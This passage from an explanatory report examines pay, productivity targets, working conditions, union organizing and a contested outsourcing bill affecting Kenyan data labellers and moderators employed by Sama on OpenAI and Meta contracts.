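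Mathenge gave his figures in pages, and it is unclear whether by "page" he meant a passage. If he did, his lowest figure matches the employees' highest. He was speaking in 2024, more than two years after the work, and called the targets "exaggerated".

The employees' figure of 150 to 250 is the best of these estimates. Three people gave it independently of the petition, less than a year after the project ended, and they described what Sama expected of them on a normal shift. Sama's figure of 70 could still be accurate for part of the project. If the passages grew longer, as Mathenge says, the company may have lowered the target, but this is a guess because neither side has published a target sheet.

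### Pay

Perrigo found that the labellers earned between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, depending on their seniority and performance. Sama told him the range was $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, but would not say which jobs paid near the top. That same week, Sama told the news site Quartz that monthly pay was 26,600 to 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323), as quoted in BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023).

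The monthly range can be turned into an hourly one. Mathenge told Kantrowitz that he worked nine hours a day, five days a week. That makes 45 hours a week and, over a year, an average of 195 hours a month:

- $210 ÷ 195 hours = about $1.08 an hour
- $323 ÷ 195 hours = about $1.66 an hour

Sama's monthly figures are therefore lower than TIME's at both ends of the range. They are also much lower than Sama's hourly range implies. At $3.74 an hour, a labeller would have earned about $729 a month, more than twice the top of Sama's monthly range.

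The hourly rate depends on the number of hours assumed. TIME probably assumed fewer than 195, because the junior labellers' salary and bonus, $240 together, come to only $1.23 an hour over that many. At 180 hours, Sama's range becomes $1.17 to $1.79, which is still lower than TIME's. Sama did not say whether the monthly figures were before or after tax, or whether they covered the OpenAI project specifically, and either could explain part of the gap between those figures and its hourly range. But Sama's statement in its defence gives no reason to doubt that most labellers earned less than $2 an hour. Mathenge's recollection of about $1, "sometimes less" in Kantrowitz's paraphrase, is slightly below the bottom of the range.

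OpenAI told Kantrowitz it believed it was paying the Sama workers $12.50 an hour. That was the price in its contract with Sama, six to nine times what the labellers took home. Sama says the money also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. These are normal costs for a contractor, so the difference was not all profit, but Sama has not published a breakdown.

Sama mainly argues that outsiders judge its pay by the wrong comparison. In its statement to Quartz, it said it paid more than double Kenya's minimum wage, "well above the living wage", and nearly twice as much as other moderation companies in east Africa. It said this was equivalent to $30 to $45 an hour in the United States.

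It is right to judge the labellers' wages against Nairobi prices, because they paid rent and bought food there. Sama's numbers are less convincing. Kenya has no single minimum wage, and Perrigo notes that the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Over 195 hours that is $296 a month, which is more than most of Sama's range. The American equivalent is even less convincing, because it treats a dollar in Nairobi as worth about $27 in the United States, and prices in the two countries differ by far less than that. Sama may have been comparing where its employees ranked among Kenyan earners rather than what their pay could buy.

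Earning the minimum wage also does not guarantee that workers can live on their pay. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* describes a later survey of Kenyan data workers in which most respondents earned the legal minimum but could not cover their costs.

### Fairwork's assessment of Sama

The most systematic outside study of working conditions at Sama is by Fairwork (2025), a research project connected with the University of Oxford that scores companies on how they treat workers. In its second assessment, published in December 2025, Fairwork gave Sama 3 out of 10.

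The five principles are pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each is worth two points, and a company can get the second only if it has earned the first. The researchers read public documents, questioned Sama's managers and interviewed workers. Outside reviewers scored the evidence separately, and Sama could then submit more evidence. Sama had agreed to take part but did not give the researchers access to its offices or let them survey the whole workforce. The researchers found 32 workers through unions, other organizations and a public call on social media, choosing mainly people who worked at Sama or had left within the past year. The group was not meant to be representative, and people with grievances may have been more likely to come forward.

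Sama earned one point each for paying the minimum wage, providing safe working conditions and giving workers decent contracts. It earned no points for management or representation. It had introduced a policy on freedom of association but recognized no independent workers' body, and interviewees said they were afraid to organize.

Fairwork tested almost exactly the claim about pay that Sama had made to Quartz. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings a month, about $238. Sama says it bases its wages on an established method for calculating a living wage, but the researchers found that it had left dependants out of the food costs, and that the salary was below independent estimates that include them. This seriously weakens an argument based on local living costs, because food is typically a poor household's biggest expense.

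The score fell from 5 in 2023, but this does not mean that conditions got worse. Sama scored zero at first that year and reached 5 after supplying more evidence and making 24 changes or promises. In 2025 the researchers gave credit only for what they could confirm was in place, and they could not confirm seven of the 24. They also found that some conditions had improved. Under their rules, a missing point means a lack of evidence and does not prove that Sama broke the standard.

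Fairwork's evaluations cannot settle what happened to the ChatGPT labellers, because Sama had given up both their project and content moderation before the first one. The people interviewed for the second mostly did other work, under newer contracts and policies. Some of what they described, such as wellness sessions that could fall outside paid hours, makes the labellers' complaint about having no time for counselling easier to believe. But complaints from 2025 cannot show how many passages Okinyi read in 2021 or whether a manager turned down a colleague's request for therapy. Sama's target sheets, payslips and appointment records from those months might show both. An inquiry by the National Assembly could have requested these records in 2023, and they may be harder to get now that Sama is winding down.

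## Union registration, new organizations and the argument over jobs

The moderators voted in May 2023 to register a union. James Oyange told Nonprofit Quarterly in 2024 that the organizers had drafted its constitution and submitted their certificate as its promoters, but the ministry had not answered their application. He thought this was because officials "view these companies as investors who are creating jobs" and feared the union would scare them off. He had also noticed that soon after the workers' stories spread, managers of the outsourcing companies began posting photographs of themselves with cabinet secretaries.

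The photographs show that the companies had access to ministers, but not that anyone asked a minister to delay the papers. A slow registry would also explain the lack of a reply.

It is not clear whether the ministry has since registered the union. Platform.coop still calls it "emerging" on its page for Kauna Malgwi's 2026–2027 fellowship, which is weak evidence that it has not. Kenya Law's *Labour Relations Act* treats a "registered trade union" as a separate category, under a Registrar of Trade Unions. The Employment Act defines a trade union more loosely, as any association of employees whose main purpose is to regulate relations with employers, so the moderators can reasonably call themselves a union without being registered. Their bigger difficulty may be that Sama, which had employed most of the leaders, no longer did any moderation, so they had no employer there to bargain with.

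Established unions had some sympathy for them. Nation reported that on the day of the vote Francis Atwoli, who heads the national union federation COTU, attacked outsourcing in his Labour Day speech, saying it facilitated modern slavery.

### Reported blacklisting

Oyange believes that a company decided not to hire him because of his organizing. In 2023 he passed an interview and the recruiter approved him, but then he heard nothing. Friends in the company's leadership later told him that his name was all over the internet as an advocate for workers' rights, and that hiring him would complicate things for them. He said the union's announcement may have slightly improved conditions in one market for a while, but that they had generally worsened after Majorel merged with Teleperformance.

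Jatani Hussein is a former Facebook moderator who reviewed posts in Oromo. In *Who Can Stop US Tech Companies From Exploiting African Labor?* (2024), he writes that after Sama laid him and his colleagues off, they applied for the same work at Majorel, which rejected all of them. He concludes that they were on a blacklist, "probably" because they had been organizing for better mental health care.

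Oyange's story is better evidence of motive than Hussein's, because people inside the company explained the decision to him. But he does not name the company, and one employer avoiding a well-known activist does not show that several employers shared a list. Hussein describes a pattern but has to guess at the reason. It is suspicious that Majorel turned away a whole group of experienced people while hiring for the same work, but that alone does not prove retaliation. Either way, these accounts help explain why some members joined the union in secret.

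### Techworker Community Africa

Mophat Okinyi and Richard Mathenge also founded Techworker Community Africa with Kings Korodi, Ogallo Albert and Terry Mghoi. The organization describes itself as an NGO, a for-profit data agency and a DAO.

The NGO offers tech workers civic education, psychological support and training. The agency hires out teams of data workers, content moderators, researchers and project managers. After a free half-hour meeting with a client, the agency draws up a plan with a timeline and milestones, which a team then carries out. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group whose members make decisions through votes that software records, often including how to spend a shared fund. The founders call theirs "worker-supporting", but in their account of how it began they do not explain who may vote or on what.

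Sundance Collab, the Sundance Institute's online film school, lists Okinyi as the founder and chief executive. Its page *Richard Mathenge* lists him as a co-founder and as "Admin" of the union.

There is little public evidence of what the organization has done for clients or workers. The organization claims on its home page to be a collective of more than 4,000 people, about ten times the union's last published membership, but the page lists no clients, finished projects or accounts. That is more than three times the number of workers Sama laid off in April 2026, so the figure more likely counts people who have signed up or are available for work than employees. The two founders' public speaking is better documented. Both appeared on a panel with the director Valerie Veatch about her documentary *Ghost in the Machine*, in which they take part. Mathenge also works on AI policy with the nonprofit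 Partnership on AI.

An organization that campaigns for workers and also sells their labour has a conflict of interest. The NGO exists because data work is often badly paid and badly run, but the agency has to win contracts and promises clients it will deliver "quickly and affordably". Sama is an uncomfortable precedent because it also began as a nonprofit and called itself ethical.

The founders know what the work is like because they have done it, which should help. But they also hold positions in the union. Okinyi was its chairperson in 2024, and Mathenge is its administrator. A labeller with a complaint against the agency could end up taking it to a union run by the same people.

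The agency could still do this fairly. Worker cooperatives sell their members' labour, and the members decide together how to price the work and divide the money. The DAO could give the agency's workers the same control if each of them had one vote, but not if votes depended on how much money someone had put in. Publishing what each client pays next to what the workers receive would also help, as would letting the workers choose representatives who are not founders. The home page includes a promise of "an equitable exchange of labor" but lists no wages or prices.

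### Malgwi's research, Mathenge's film and the Data Labelers Association

Malgwi, whose own organization is the Digital Rights and Mental Health Initiative Africa, will use the fellowship to document how work on AI platforms harms moderators' mental health in the global South. Her case studies are the African Content Moderators Union and the African Tech Worker Cooperative, which she is examining as examples of workers organizing and caring for one another.

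As a leader of the union, she can get moderators to tell her things they might not tell an outsider, but she is also assessing her own organization. Her research could give a much fuller account of what moderators go through and what helps them. But two case studies cannot measure how often the work makes people ill, which is what the companies dispute.

Mathenge made his 2024 film about the union for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own industry. Adio Dinika, one of the project's researchers, travelled to Nairobi to help with the interviews. The film features Okinyi, Korodi and a third former Sama worker, Maureen. In the accompanying text, Mathenge calls for living wages, open pay scales, fair recruitment, training, chances of promotion and industry-wide standards, and says that unions "can and should play an important role".

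His demand for "performance-based incentives" is surprising, because several ChatGPT labellers had complained that pressure to be productive kept them from getting counselling. A bonus for speed would add to that pressure, though a bonus for accuracy might not.

Other Kenyan workers lead the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns on many of the same issues. Its president is Joan Kinyua. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company, then worked a second job sending sexual messages to strangers as the human behind AI chatbots. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. The association wants better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. In February 2026 it signed up new members in the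 Nairobi Arboretum at one of its largest events so far. Asia says his boss in the chatbot job was an algorithm. For people in that position, an association may be more practical than a union that needs a workplace and a manager to negotiate with.

### The government's case and the outsourcing bill

Oyange's complaint that officials side with investors became much more credible on 9 December 2024, when President William Ruto spoke at a town hall in Nairobi. He recalled Sama's legal trouble and announced that "we have changed the law, so nobody will take you to court again". Perrigo (2024), in *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits*, reports that Ruto also said Sama had planned to move to Uganda because Kenyans were giving it trouble.

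The government's argument is about jobs. Kenya has many unemployed young people, and outsourcing companies can move their work to India or the Philippines if Kenya looks risky. Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader, drafted the bill and said it was in the interest of unemployed youth. He said "industry players" had asked for the change but did not name them. Meta told Perrigo that it had not advocated for changes to these laws. Odanga Madung, a technology analyst in Nairobi, said that Ruto had run for office on economic transformation and that lawsuits against outsourcing companies were hindering it.

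The bill does not do what Ruto promised. Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which three clauses deal with outsourcing:

- Clause 10 changes the Employment Act's definition of an employee to include people who work remotely or on site for an outsourcing company.
- Clause 11 requires the outsourcing company to make sure its workers have the tools they need, even if someone else owns those tools. It also makes the company answerable for every claim that its workers bring under their employment contracts. The company could not defend itself by saying that another company benefited from the work.
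- Clause 12 makes similar changes to the workplace safety law and adds remote locations to its definition of a workplace.

A contractor like Sama would therefore find it harder to escape a lawsuit. Perrigo writes that the bill explicitly protects the contractors' clients instead. That is probably the intention, but the published clauses are less explicit. They make the contractor responsible, but not explicitly the only responsible party, and they don't mention suing a client. They also keep the Employment Act's definition of a contract of service, which can be "expressed or implied", so moderators could still argue that they had an implied contract with Meta.

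But clause 11, which covers tools, would weaken that argument. Justice Ongaya found in 2023 that Meta was the moderators' employer partly because it supplied the digital workspace. Under the clause, a client could own the software while the contractor remained responsible for providing it.

Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, does not expect the bill to stop the existing cases, because they rest on constitutional rights as well as employment law. She agrees that the law needs updating for new kinds of work but says the bill offers workers no protection. That is a slight overstatement, since the bill would clearly extend the safety law to people who label data at home for an outsourcing company. The ChatGPT labellers asked in 2023 for harmful content to be named as a hazard, but the bill does not do this.

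Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, makes a more modest case for the bill. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), he told members in July 2026 that the Employment Act has not kept up with remote work because it assumes an appointment letter and a physical place of work. The definitions he wants to replace do not support this very well. The Act already covers anyone employed for wages, even under an oral contract, and its definition of an employee does not mention an office. Clause 10 might remove some doubt about remote workers, but it could do so without clause 11.

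### The bill's progress and the challenge to it

Mzalendo also lists a different bill with the same name, about financial institutions. Ruto signed that bill on 11 December 2024, two days after the town hall, and may have had it in mind when he said the law had changed. Kipruto (2026) still confuses the two, describing the outsourcing bill in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* as mainly about banking, microfinance and industrial regulation, although that bill contains nothing on banking or microfinance.

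The Senate passed the outsourcing bill on 7 August 2025. Five days later, Mutemi, Kinyua and the moderator Naftali Wambalo held a press conference to oppose it, shown in a photograph in Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*. In July 2026, while the bill was before the National Assembly, leaders of the Kenya Union of Gig Workers and the Africa Tech Workers Movement asked for changes to all three clauses.

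*Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) identifies at least 12 publicly documented dealings between the government and technology companies since 2023. An Italian version, *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026), reports that parliament approved the outsourcing changes in August 2026 but does not mention the president's assent, so it is unclear whether the changes are now law. Oyange told the reporters that the government had left the workers on their own and was siding with big tech.

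Thirty-five tech workers, including moderators and ride-hailing workers, had already challenged the bill in the High Court with the Oversight Lab's support. They argued that the Senate had acted unconstitutionally by passing it without holding public participation sessions, and they sought an urgent order to stop the National Assembly from considering it. Nderi (2025) reports in *Kenya* that the workers also alleged that Meta and Sama had lobbied for the bill after losing in the Court of Appeal, and that technology companies had threatened to leave Kenya unless it passed.

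Cheruiyot's remark about industry players supports the claim that somebody lobbied, but it doesn't show that Meta did, or that anyone went beyond a request and threatened to leave. The court set a hearing for 14 October 2025. The National Assembly was debating the bill in July 2026, so if the workers got the order they sought, it did not last.

Mutemi told Perrigo "there's a way to achieve both" more jobs and an end to exploitation in Kenya. Mathenge takes a similar view. He wants the companies to invest in training and form partnerships with schools and universities, which presupposes that they will stay. He says AI can be "truly transformative" only if its workers are treated with dignity.

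The price of the ChatGPT contract gives this view some support. Doubling a labeller's wage from $1.50 to $3 an hour would have added 12% to the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI was paying, before any extra tax. That increase might lose some contracts, but it is small compared with the gap between wages in Nairobi and San Francisco. Open-ended liability for psychological harm is harder to price, and companies may fear it more than higher wages.

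### Whether lawsuits have cost Kenya jobs

Most of the evidence on this comes from Sama, and it is mixed. Sama announced its exit from content moderation eight months after Motaung sued, but denied that his allegations were the reason. Even if the lawsuit pushed Sama out, the work did not leave Kenya at first. Hussein says it moved to Majorel, and the moderators made the same claim in court, according to Mwanaspoti's *Kenyan Facebook content moderators form union*. He and his colleagues describe losing their jobs to other people in the same city.

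The lawsuits did not quickly drive away Sama or Meta's other work either. By May 2024 Sama had a new Nairobi headquarters, and Ruto attended the ribbon-cutting. Sama kept labelling data for Meta until April 2026, almost four years after Motaung sued.

The immediate cause of the 1,108 dismissals that month was Meta's decision to end the contract. Nzomo (2026), in *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract*, reports that Sama tried and failed to persuade Meta to preserve the roles. Annepeace Alwala, who runs Sama in Kenya, said only that "client programmes evolve" and did not blame the lawsuits. Nzomo says the earlier disputes still affect how clients assess risk, so they may have contributed. But he emphasizes Kenya's dependence on a few American companies more, because they can automate the work or move it abroad at short notice. The Senate had passed the outsourcing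 bill eight months earlier, but Meta still ended the contract.

The government's best evidence came in November 2026, when Sama told its creditors that lawsuits had caused its liquidation. The lawsuits must have cost it money and may have put off new clients. But Sama was explaining its own failure, and seven months earlier it had lost a contract that Nzomo calls central to its operations in Kenya. It would probably have been in serious trouble even without the lawsuits.

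Investors still appear interested in Kenya. A few weeks before the April dismissals, the government announced that ADEC Innovations, another outsourcing company, had pledged $10 million and 2,000 jobs. The announcement came about 18 months after the Court of Appeal allowed the moderators' cases against Meta to continue. Those jobs are only promised so far, and nobody can count the companies that chose another country without saying so.

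Clause 11 makes outsourcing companies responsible for every employment claim their workers bring, which is a strange remedy if lawsuits frighten those companies. It makes more sense as a way to attract their clients, who decide where the work goes. Workers who won a claim would then depend on the outsourcing company having enough money to pay them, and Sama is already selling its assets.
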